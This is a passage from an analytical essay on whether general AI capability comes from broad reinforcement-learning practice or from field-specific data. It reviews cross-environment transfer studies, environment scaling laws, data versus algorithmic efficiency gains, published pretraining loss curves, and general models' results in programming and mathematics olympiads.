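The essay's estimate of the practice required starts from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person who spent five minutes on each would need 50,000 hours, or about six years without a break. R1's RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Barnett and colleagues asked how much practice developers would need if they spent as much computation on RL as on pretraining a leading model, which they put at roughly 6 × 10²⁶ operations. If the number of attempts per problem stays the same, a thousand times the computation uses a thousand times the practice:

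$$6\ \text{years} \times \frac{6\times 10^{26}}{6\times 10^{23}} = 6{,}000\ \text{years}$$

Future training may use more or fewer attempts per task, so they treat 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude. They estimate that a person would need tens of thousands of years to write GPT-3's training text.

This calculation shows how much practice a large computing budget could use, but it doesn't show that this much practice would make a model general. The essay relies on the comparison with GPT-3 to support that claim. One difference is that people had already written GPT-3's training text for other reasons, while someone has to build RL tasks and a way to score them.

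Barnett and colleagues propose to get most of the tasks from existing software, an approach they call replication training. The model receives a detailed specification of a program and has to write its own version. A developer can then run both programs on the same inputs and check whether they behave identically. The first targets would be simple tools, such as obscure encryption programs, followed by websites, professional software and games. They expect this work to teach models to follow long instructions exactly, notice their own mistakes and keep going on projects that would take a person months.

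Barnett and colleagues concede that thorough tests are hard to write and that engineers seldom have to copy a program exactly. They also doubt that replication training would lead to full automation, because a model that can build complex software from a precise specification may still be poor at management and at planning outside software.

### What counts as a new environment

Suppose that a model practises in a simulated online shop. A developer could have it attempt the same purchase more often, give it other things to buy, or move it to a warehouse system with different commands and no search box. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that only the move to a system with different rules teaches a model to cope when rules change. They measure how much two environments *E* and *E*′ differ by

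$$d(E,E') = \sup_{\pi} D\big(P(z\mid \pi,E),\,P(z\mid \pi,E')\big)$$

Here *z* is the record of what an agent sees, does and receives as feedback over a fixed number of steps, π is the agent's strategy, and *D* measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The distance is zero if no strategy under consideration could tell the environments apart. A supplier who rewrites a shop's code without changing its behaviour therefore adds no variety.

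Zhang and colleagues report no experiments of their own. They largely accept that training on more tasks in one environment may be enough for a model that will always work with the same software.

Agents handle new facts more easily than new rules. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents in an invented world and then tested them in newly generated ones, including one ten times larger. It reports similar performance in the new worlds, although they shared no facts with any training data. The agents had clearly learned to search rather than memorised answers, but the kinds of question and the tools were the same as in training.

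### Practice in one environment at a time

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) changed the rules as well. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments and tested them in all five. In WebShop, the agent buys a product that fits a description, and in SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine. In TextCraft it makes items from the game Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid. The table shows the changes in the larger model's scores, in points.

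| Trained in | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the larger model gained 41 points in the environments it had trained on and 3.4 points in others, while the smaller model gained 51 and 3.3. But training only on WebShop's easy tasks raised the larger model's score on the hard ones from 17 to 78, so skills carried over well to harder tasks when the rules stayed the same.

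The average effects are small, but some individual effects are large. Training in SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 29 to 47. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box, while the trained one searched for the key details. Training in BabyAI lowered the WebShop score from 29 to 10. BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on that list.

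Adding a second environment did not reliably help. A model trained in TextCraft scored 38 on WebShop, but its score fell to 23 after further training in BabyAI. Training on a mixture of all five environments gave good results in each, but this did not test Mechanize's prediction because none of the environments was unfamiliar to the model.

Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta got worse results with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026). They used WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. In their first set of experiments, training in ALFWorld lowered Llama's WebShop success rate from 34% to 15%, whereas the same training had raised the larger Qwen model's WebShop score from 29 to 34. Part of the difference may be that Llama could hardly do WebShop tasks before a short period of practice, and later training may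 easily have undone what it had just learned.

For a second set, they first had Llama imitate examples from every environment except Sokoban. RL in any one environment then lowered the success rates in all the others. The examples reduced the losses in the environments they came from. Training in Sokoban now lowered the WebShop rate only from 38% to 34%, compared with a fall from 34% to 15% without them. But after training in WebShop, the Sokoban rate fell from 14% to 9%, whereas it had held steady in the first set. This favours the view that each field needs its own data, at least for a model of this size.

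Training in realistic environments did not transfer better. After training on Sokoban's abstract grid, the model succeeded at 13% of SciWorld tasks, compared with 10% after training in ALFWorld, even though ALFWorld's tasks resemble SciWorld's. Liu and colleagues suggest that training preserves other skills better when the model has to read more at each step and plan further ahead. Four environments are too few to establish this, but the researchers tested the effect of more reading by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to about half of the practice attempts. The combined success rate in the other environments rose in all six comparisons, by 6% to 33% in relative terms. All but one of the rates for individual environments were still lower than before RL.

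Written reasoning mattered more. In the first set of experiments, a model trained in ALFWorld without writing out its thoughts improved slightly more there than one that did, but its WebShop success rate dropped to 0.8%, compared with 15% for the model that had reasoned. In six of seven comparisons, models trained without written reasoning did worse in other environments. A model can apparently master one environment through habits that don't work elsewhere, and reasoning makes this less likely.

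### One workplace and a larger model

Surge, the data supplier, got broader gains from a single environment. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of customer support at an online shop for computer parts, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies. Surge trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, once on each of 1,000 tasks. Its pass rate on 150 new tasks from the same environment rose from 25% to 37%.

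It also improved on outside tests. On BFCL Parallel, which requires calling several software functions at once, its score rose by 4.5 points to 95.5%. On τ²-Bench Retail, another simulation of customer service, it rose by 7.4 points to 76.1%. The Retail gain is not very surprising, since the work is so similar. Toolathlon is a better test of breadth, with 108 long tasks that include managing servers and marking coursework. Its pass rate on Toolathlon rose from 18.8% to 25.6%.

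Some useful habits apply to almost any office software. Corecraft's search tool returns at most ten results, so a model that receives exactly ten orders should request the next page in case there are more. The same habit would help in a hospital database. The trained model averaged 33 steps on Toolathlon instead of 28, which may mean that it checked more of its work.

Mehta and colleagues credit the environment's quality, diversity and realism, but they were testing their own company's product and did not compare it with a simpler version. Their result shows that training in one environment can produce widely useful habits, but it does not show that variety is the reason. Model size may also matter. *EnvScaler* (2026) trained several smaller models on synthetic tool environments and found that the benefit of RL depended on the model. It attributes the smallest model's weaker results to strategies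 that did not carry over well to unseen environments.

### Fewer environments with better scoring

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that type commands into a computer terminal. The researchers started with TMax, a public collection of about 15,000 synthetic environments. An automated review found faults in more than 60% of them, including tests that did not match the task. The researchers removed the faulty environments and the tasks that GPT-5.4 failed twice, which left about 3,500.

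Their training recipe, River, used this smaller set. On one benchmark, the average gain from RL for models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters was 106% larger than with the full collection, and on another it was 30% larger. The figures for the full collection came from TMax's developers, and the training set-ups differed slightly. Even so, adding thousands of environments with unreliable scoring seems to have done more harm than good.

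Yao and colleagues then sorted the environments into eight categories, such as debugging, data processing and security, and trained copies of one model on eight, six, four or two of them. The copy trained on all eight solved 53.9% of about 300 new tasks, up from 32.3% before RL. The copies trained on six, four and two categories solved 55.2%, 53.6% and 49.2%. Training on just two categories, debugging and system administration, therefore produced nearly four-fifths of the gain from all eight. That copy's success rate on data processing, which was not in its RL training, rose from 29% to 48%.

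This transfer is much stronger than what Xi and colleagues found, but all the tasks came from one collection and used the same kind of terminal. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, Yao and colleagues mostly varied the tasks rather than the rules. The copy trained on two categories also had only about 800 environments, so its slightly lower score could reflect less practice rather than less variety.

Variety in the examples used before RL made a clear difference. Yao and colleagues prepared two sets of about 13,600 worked examples, one narrow and one covering a wider range of commands and tools. Models trained to imitate either set performed about equally well at first, but after identical RL the model trained on the more varied set was well ahead. The researchers conclude that earlier training supplies individual skills, while RL mainly teaches a model when to use and combine them. If so, a few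 environments could teach a general way of working, but a developer would still need examples from many fields to supply the skills.

### Software that divides the work

The software around a model, called a harness, can also do some of the combining. It determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and what happens to its output. According to *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026), Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab argue that a good harness can make an unfamiliar task look familiar. Zhang told Scientific American that a model that can do two tasks separately often does worse when it gets both at once. He developed the recursive language model, which can split a long task into parts, send each part to a separate language model call and combine the answers.

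Suppose that a company wants the total annual value of all its supplier contracts that renew automatically before June, and that it has 200 contracts. A model that has only ever answered questions about one contract at a time would find the whole pile unfamiliar, and might lose track or skip some. With the harness, the contracts stay in a file outside the model's prompt. The model writes a short program that sends each contract to a fresh call with the same question: "Does this renew automatically before June, and what is it worth per year?" The program then computes

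$$F(x_1,\dots,x_{200}) = \sum_{i=1}^{200} f(x_i)$$

where *f*(*x*) is the annual value of contract *x* if it renews before June, and zero otherwise. Each call involves one contract, which the model can handle, and the main model sees only the instructions and a list of 200 numbers. Every step therefore resembles something in training even if the whole task does not. As the blogger shashikant86, in *RLM Code*, summarises the argument, generalisation can come from the harness as well as from training a larger model on more tasks.

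The same plan works for other material. If a hospital wants to know how much it spent on one drug across 500 patient records, the model can again ask the same question about each record and add up the answers. A model that learned the plan from contracts would need no practice on patient records, provided it could read a single one. The newsletter writer maeste reports that a recursive model trained on short tasks could handle tasks 8 to 32 times longer. Hurley notes that Ben Burtenshaw reproduced the transfer between tasks of the same structure with Qwen3-4B, a small model.

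However, splitting a task can introduce errors. If each call is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Splitting also fails if the parts depend on each other, for example when one contract cancels the renewal clause in another. *Harnesses Are Not Uniformly Better* reports that more elaborate harnesses sometimes lowered the final success rate, and that specifying only the first few steps could work better than scripting the whole task.

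A model might also apply a familiar plan where it does not belong, as the model trained in BabyAI seems to have done. When Hurley tested for this, a trained model never chose the wrong way to combine answers more often than the untrained one did. One accuracy result suggested harm, but the size of the effect changed with the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a run.

Who supplies the plan matters for the wider dispute. If engineers must write a separate harness for insurance, nursing and logistics, they are still doing domain-specific work, but in code instead of data. If one harness lets the model make its own plans, developers need much less data about combinations of skills. The model must still be able to do each part of the work, and dividing the work can't supply a fact that is missing from every document.

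### Measuring a scaling law

Several groups have measured how performance changes with the number of training environments. *Agent World Model* (2026) found that training on 10 synthetic environments made a model much worse, but training on 100 improved it substantially and training on 526 improved it further. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with about 2,000, with smaller gains after 500. One web-search test accounted for about half of that rise. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports steady improvement as the number of simulated training apps increased from 240 to 969, but its test apps were also synthetic.

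The early fall in *Agent World Model* suggests that results from training on one or two environments may not hold for training on thousands. A model trained on ten environments can learn the quirks of each, but this becomes harder as the number grows. The experiments by Xi and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues are therefore weaker evidence against Mechanize than they first appear.

At least two projects have fitted or claimed a scaling law for training environments. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), credits RLVE, a 2025 project, with a scaling law across 400 environments. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separated the number of distinct worlds, such as software projects, apps or websites, from the number of variants of each. Spreading 64 variants evenly across eight worlds instead of one raised success on new software projects from 18.0% to 26.1%.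 The fitted exponents were 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for variants.

A simple law of this type gives the failure rate in new environments as

$$\text{failure}(W) = F + c\,W^{-\alpha}$$

where *W* is the number of training worlds, *c* is a constant, α determines how quickly extra worlds help, and *F* is the share of failures that no number of worlds would remove. With α at 0.44, halving the removable part takes about five times as many worlds. With α at 0.28, it takes about 12 times as many.

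A low *F* with a high α would favour the third view, and a high *F* would favour field-by-field training. If α is 0.44, a developer who starts with eight worlds would need about 1,500 to cut the removable failures by 90%, which is within the range that Mechanize has in mind. If α is 0.1, the developer would need 80 billion. If *F* is 50%, even unlimited variety would leave a model failing half of its tasks in a new workplace until it had some practice there or someone told it the local facts.

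Nobody has measured these numbers over a range wide enough to settle the question. Going from one software project to another is a much smaller change than going from programming to nursing, so a law fitted to software projects may not hold across professions. The 1,000 environments in *Agent World Model* all use the same type of database and the same tool interface. Even if each of their 10,000 tasks took a person an hour, they would provide just over one year of continuous practice, compared with the 10,000 years in Mechanize's estimate. When *Rufus-Air* (2026) used this collection to train a model, it kept only about 2,000 of the tasks after removing those that were faulty, too easy or too hard.

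These curves also measure how well a model does in a new environment without practice there, whereas Mechanize predicts that models will adapt quickly. A direct test would train models on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments, giving each model the same total amount of practice and excluding whole professions from training. It would then count how many examples each model needed to become competent in one of the excluded professions.

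## How much past progress came from better data

Developers can improve a model by using more computation, changing its design or training method, or giving it better data. Only domain-specific data supports the case for field-by-field training, so the kind of data matters as much as data's share of past progress.

### Comparing improvements by the computation they save

It is hard to compare a new filter for web pages with a new network design directly, so researchers ask how much computation each one saves. The compute efficiency gain is the factor by which an improvement cuts the computation needed to reach a given performance:

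$$G = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(P)}{C_{\text{new}}(P)}$$

where *C*(*P*) is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to reach performance *P*. Suppose that a model trained on unfiltered web pages needs 8 × 10¹⁹ operations to score 60% on a test, and the same model trained on filtered pages needs 2 × 10¹⁹. The filter has a gain of 4. If a better training method then halves the requirement to 10¹⁹, it has a gain of 2, and the two improvements together have a gain of 8. A developer who keeps spending 8 × 10¹⁹ operations now gets a model that would have taken eight times as much computation before.

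In a February 2026 guide for Epoch AI, Anson Ho reviewed estimates of the yearly gain. Most central estimates for pretraining fell between 3-fold and 20-fold a year. Ho's best guess for all training was about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

The range is wide because the estimates are indirect. Researchers take published models, estimate how much computation each one used, and credit software with whatever improvement the computation does not explain. If they assume that extra computation helps less, they have to credit software with more. The result is often called "algorithmic progress", but it includes better data as well as better algorithms.

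Ho suspects that algorithms alone could not have produced such large gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10 times a year would compound to about a millionfold between them, yet their designs are not very different. Ho offers two explanations, which could both be true. Much of the gain may have come from better data, and a few algorithms may save more computation in larger training runs.

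### Old models on new data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the effects of data and model design separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public text dataset and a published recipe for building and training a model. They then trained models using different combinations of the two, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 dataset, with up to 10¹⁹ operations each.

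The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's and differed in network design, training method and settings. The 2019 text was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. By 2025, collections such as UltraFineWeb drew on scrapes of the whole web and used much more sophisticated filters. Some developers, for instance, train a separate model to predict which pages will improve a language model's performance.

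Patel and Han could not fairly compare these models by their loss on a fixed text, because each model would have an advantage on text similar to its own training data. They used OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. At 10¹⁹ operations, changing from 2019 to 2025 data improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and changing the models improved it by a factor of 3.7.

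The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. Patel and Han fitted the scores with

$$\text{score}(i,j) \approx \mu + m_i + d_j$$

where μ is a constant, *m* is the contribution of the recipe from year *i*, and *d* is the contribution of the data from year *j*. This explained 88% of the variation in scores. New data therefore helped old and new models by similar amounts, and a developer in 2019 could have benefited from 2025 data without waiting for 2025 models.

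Data contributed roughly 65% of the combined efficiency gain from data and models, measured by how many times each halved the computation. Data's gain of 12.0 is about 3.6 halvings, and the models' gain of 3.7 is about 1.9. Patel and Han summarise the result by saying that data gave 3.24 times as much gain as models, but comparing halvings is better because efficiency gains multiply.

If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. That is well below most of the estimates Ho reviewed. Even 3 times a year would compound to 729 times over six years. Much of the progress in those estimates must therefore have come from something the experiment left out, and data's share of all the progress could be far from 65%.

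The experiment was also very small. Barnett and colleagues' figure for pretraining a leading model is about 60 million times Patel and Han's largest budget. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for larger models, because a small model has little capacity and poor text wastes it. Large models can learn from mediocre pages. Strict filtering can even harm them, because it leaves so little text that the model must repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

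A small experiment also understates the value of better models. Patel and Han think the main achievement of model research was to make large training runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable, running out of memory or becoming extremely slow. If a 2019 design breaks down in a very large run, it never reaches the target performance, so the advantage of a design that does can't be measured as a gain in compute efficiency.

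The results cover only pretraining. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text, meaning text written by other models, can extend a collection without harming performance. They call this question crucial, because developers can't keep improving data forever by filtering the same web pages.

### What counts as algorithmic progress

Beren Millidge had earlier proposed a similar experiment and predicted that most of the gain would come from the datasets. His main example was Qwen3, which has almost the same design and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to data, though he was writing from experience and gave no detailed measurements. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's also included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3's dataset was also bigger,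 and training on more text takes more computation, so data quality doesn't explain all of the difference.

Ho considers this the best case for data and adds the example of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with only 3% of the computation, a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency. But that figure excludes the computation used to train the teacher. A company can use distillation to make a copy of its best model that needs less computation, but this does not explain how the best model became so good. Ho also notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

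Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attribute much more progress to algorithms. An earlier estimate was that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and they identified changes that explain a factor of 6,930. Most of that gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, and from the discovery in 2022 that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used.

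Both changes save more computation in larger training runs. Ho describes a comparison in which a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The researchers extrapolated the trend to 10²³ operations from experiments that went only to 10¹⁸, so the total is very uncertain.

The algorithms identified in the paper leave a factor of about 3.2 unexplained. Some readers attributed this to data, but a co-author has rejected that reading. The paper does not claim that data explains the gap, which could also come from better ways of dividing text into tokens or from many small innovations. It also does not rule out a larger role for data, because it measured efficiency by loss rather than by test performance. Training on thousands of science questions may greatly raise a model's science score without making it much better at predicting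 web pages.

These findings are compatible with Patel and Han's. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the largest change in Gundlach and colleagues' account had already happened. Byrnes (2026) writes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the 2022 correction made little difference until training runs became very large. An experiment that starts in 2019 and stays small would miss most of the benefit of both changes.

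Byrnes thinks that, apart from these two changes, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably given a total gain of about 10 times. As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this reduction might come from four factors multiplied together: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code that uses the hardware better, and 8 from better data.

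The factors of 5 and 8 are fairly close to the 3.7 and 12.0 that Patel and Han measured. But Byrnes chose his factors to show that a total of 600 was plausible, and he says he has no experience training language models.

His readers disagreed about how to classify some improvements. One pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, needed about a tenth as much computation as two models from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. No algorithm in Gopher's published description obviously explained the difference, and the reader took this as evidence that DeepMind had better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books as the other models' data. Either explanation could be right, because nobody has trained Gopher's design on the other models' data.

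Another reader argued that synthetic data should count as algorithmic progress, since developers use algorithms to make it. The same reader found it difficult to say whether RL methods or RL tasks had caused more of the improvement from RL. Neither is useful without the other, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. Patel and Han could separate the effects of data from those of models because the effects were nearly additive.

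### Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders could not see how much leading companies' pretraining had improved. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques developers use for specific abilities are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. This is a strong version of the view that progress depends on one general ability.

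OpenAI reports its loss as log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After seeing the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". Doing the same for every token in a text gives

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct token. The loss would be zero if the model were always certain and right.

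overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses are what a model would get if it gave every correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively.

Most of the fall in loss is recent. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly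 seven years instead of about one.

The sudden change may have more to do with OpenAI than with AI research in general. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research and a lot of unused computing power within a few months. gw calls this the default explanation, which any alternative would have to improve on.

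Anthropic's figures give some support to this explanation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing the loss of Anthropic's models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that the companies use different texts and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat.

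OpenAI's test text comes from its own computer code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has objected that recent models may do better on it because developers now train them on more code. In that case, some of the apparent gain in general ability would come from domain-specific data. To examine this, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took the pretrained models behind 19 open reasoning models and measured their loss on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, which makes Ord's explanation less likely, though these were not OpenAI's models.

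Even a perfect measure of loss would not show what caused it to fall. A company can lower a model's loss with more computation, better algorithms or better data, and OpenAI's chart does not show how much computation each model used. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computation on the horizontal axis. That would separate the effect of computation from everything else, but not the effect of data from that of algorithms.

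### What reinforcement learning added

GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but very different scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to RL. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o's pretrained model, which would explain the similar loss. Ivanov quotes a trend in which the best ECI score rises by about 16.6 points a year. At that rate, the 22-point difference equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier.

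Pretraining loss doesn't reflect this kind of improvement, because developers measure it before RL begins. Kaplan writes that large-scale RL greatly increased the capabilities of Anthropic's models but hardly changed their loss, so loss doesn't capture much of what makes models capable. He also writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This fits Ho's view that software matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how much of the software progress came from better data.

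Ivanov's study gives a rough idea of how much progress occurs outside pretraining. He fitted the ECI scores of his 19 models with

$$\text{ECI} \approx a + bL + ct$$

where *L* is the loss of the underlying pretrained model and *t* is the release date of the finished one. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. The value of *c* was 6.9, meaning that among models with equally good pretraining, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open reasoning models improved, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

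Besides the difference in RL, o3 uses more computation on each question than GPT-4o because it is a reasoning model. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. According to Techkoll, METR proposed this as a possible reason the ECI did not speed up in 2026 when OpenAI's loss did. A company might have better pretraining in one year and better use of thinking time in another, and the index would reflect both.

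Still, the timing of past speedups suggests that they came from RL. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies began to focus on RL. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of posts, notes that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. One possible explanation is that each company's progress roughly doubled in speed when it began to use RL for reasoning on a large scale.

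Progress also accelerated more on some tests than on others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in one of the four measures it examined, which used results from WeirdML V2. In this test, a model writes machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not focused their RL on work under such tight limits. If that is right, RL raised performance most on the kinds of task models had practised. A single test is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the training experiments in which gains often failed to transfer.

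The rise from 127 to 149 therefore doesn't show whether RL gave o3 a general skill or mainly improved it at mathematics, code and similar work, which many of the index's benchmarks test. OpenAI could find out by comparing the two models on subjects it left out of o3's RL.

### General-purpose and domain-specific data

Most of the data improvement that Patel and Han studied came from collecting more of the web and choosing better pages. This data is general-purpose, since nobody collected it for a particular field, and so are the books used to train Gopher. Synthetic text can also be general-purpose, for example when a model rewrites confusing web pages in clearer language. Even if data caused 95% of past progress, developers might have achieved that progress without preparing separate material for each field.

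However, a filter trained to find pages that raise test scores tends to select pages that resemble the tests. Nanochat was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and Byrnes compared it with GPT-2 on knowledge and reasoning. Its advantage would probably have been smaller on questions about celebrity gossip. Millidge similarly guesses that Llama 2 would do better than Qwen3 on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008. He thinks "high quality" data mostly means data that matches the tasks developers care about. If he is right, some of the 12.0 gain comes from choosing text that suits school-style questions, and the gain would be smaller on other kinds of test.

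Synthetic questions in mathematics or coding are more clearly domain-specific. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) suggests that some developers may have worked specifically on mathematics. It estimated how efficiently different models turned computation into test scores. In mathematics, a model near the top of the range was 186 times as efficient as one near the bottom, a larger gap than for the tests as a whole. The developers could have used better mathematical data, RL or both, and the scores alone do not show which.

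No one has measured how much of Patel and Han's 12.0-fold data gain came from general-purpose improvements and how much from text that happened to suit the tests. On a log scale, general-purpose improvements would account for about 72% of the gain if they contributed a factor of 6 and the test-suited text a factor of 2, and about 28% if those factors were reversed.

A variation on their experiment could do so. Researchers would take the 2025 text, replace every page about medicine with the same amount of equally good text on other subjects, train a model on the result, and give it medical questions. If the model kept most of its advantage over one trained on 2019 text, the improvement would have come mainly from better general text rather than from medical pages. Researchers would ideally separate questions that ask for a fact, such as the usual dose of a drug, from questions that supply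 the facts and ask for a conclusion, because reasoning can't supply a missing fact. Training at 10¹⁹ operations would be cheap, but models that small may do little better than guess on medical questions that require reasoning, so a useful test would need much larger training runs.

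## Where general models match specialised systems and where they fall short

If general reasoning can replace domain-specific data, a general model trained on little data from a field should match specialised systems in that field. General models have beaten dedicated translation engines, but only after training on a great deal of multilingual text. They have also caught up with specialised systems in programming and mathematics and come close in parts of biology, and the data they trained on matters there too.

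### Programming contests

In 2024 OpenAI entered a specialised system, o1-ioi, in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that, to build o1-ioi, the company gave its reasoning model o1 extra reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, and its engineers designed a strategy for choosing which answers to submit.

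The contest splits each problem into subtasks. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs, ran them on 256 random test inputs and grouped the programs whose outputs matched on every input. It ranked the groups using a scoring formula that the engineers had tuned on earlier contests. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit as for human contestants. It scored 213 points, better than about half of the contestants. Submitting 50 of its programs per problem at random would have scored about 156.

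OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3 without this strategy. For each problem, it submitted the 50 of o3's 1,024 answers that had used the most computation. o3 scored 396 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It had developed its own checking method during RL. When an answer was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared the two programs' outputs.

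So o3 didn't need the hand-built strategy, but it may have needed programming data. It had much more RL than o1, and the paper doesn't break that training down by subject. Ratings on the contest website Codeforces roughly show how much each change helped. o1 had a rating of 1673. A small amount of extra programming RL raised this by 134 points, and the selection strategy added another 407. o3 was 510 points higher still. The gain from extra programming RL was therefore small, but o3's training may have included far more of it.

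Hand-built strategies still help weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold level on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, by grouping and ranking its programs much as o1-ioi had. This fits Sutton's observation that built-in expertise helps at first and matters less as computation grows. But developers still prepare data for this one kind of contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a pipeline that also includes selected contest problems, synthetic worked solutions and RL.

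### Olympiad mathematics

Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 with specialised systems. The main one wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, says the geometry problem took 19 seconds but combinatorics was much harder for AI. Two of the six problems that year were in combinatorics, and Sanderson thinks DeepMind would have won gold if there had been more geometry instead.

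A year later, general language models reached gold standard with proofs in ordinary language instead of a formal one. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that basically every frontier model had done so. But these models had plenty of mathematical data. When Google DeepMind announced its 2025 result, it wrote that it had given its Gemini model a curated collection of good solutions and some general hints about olympiad problems. Sanderson calls it the contest's "dirty secret" that people can train for many of its problems.

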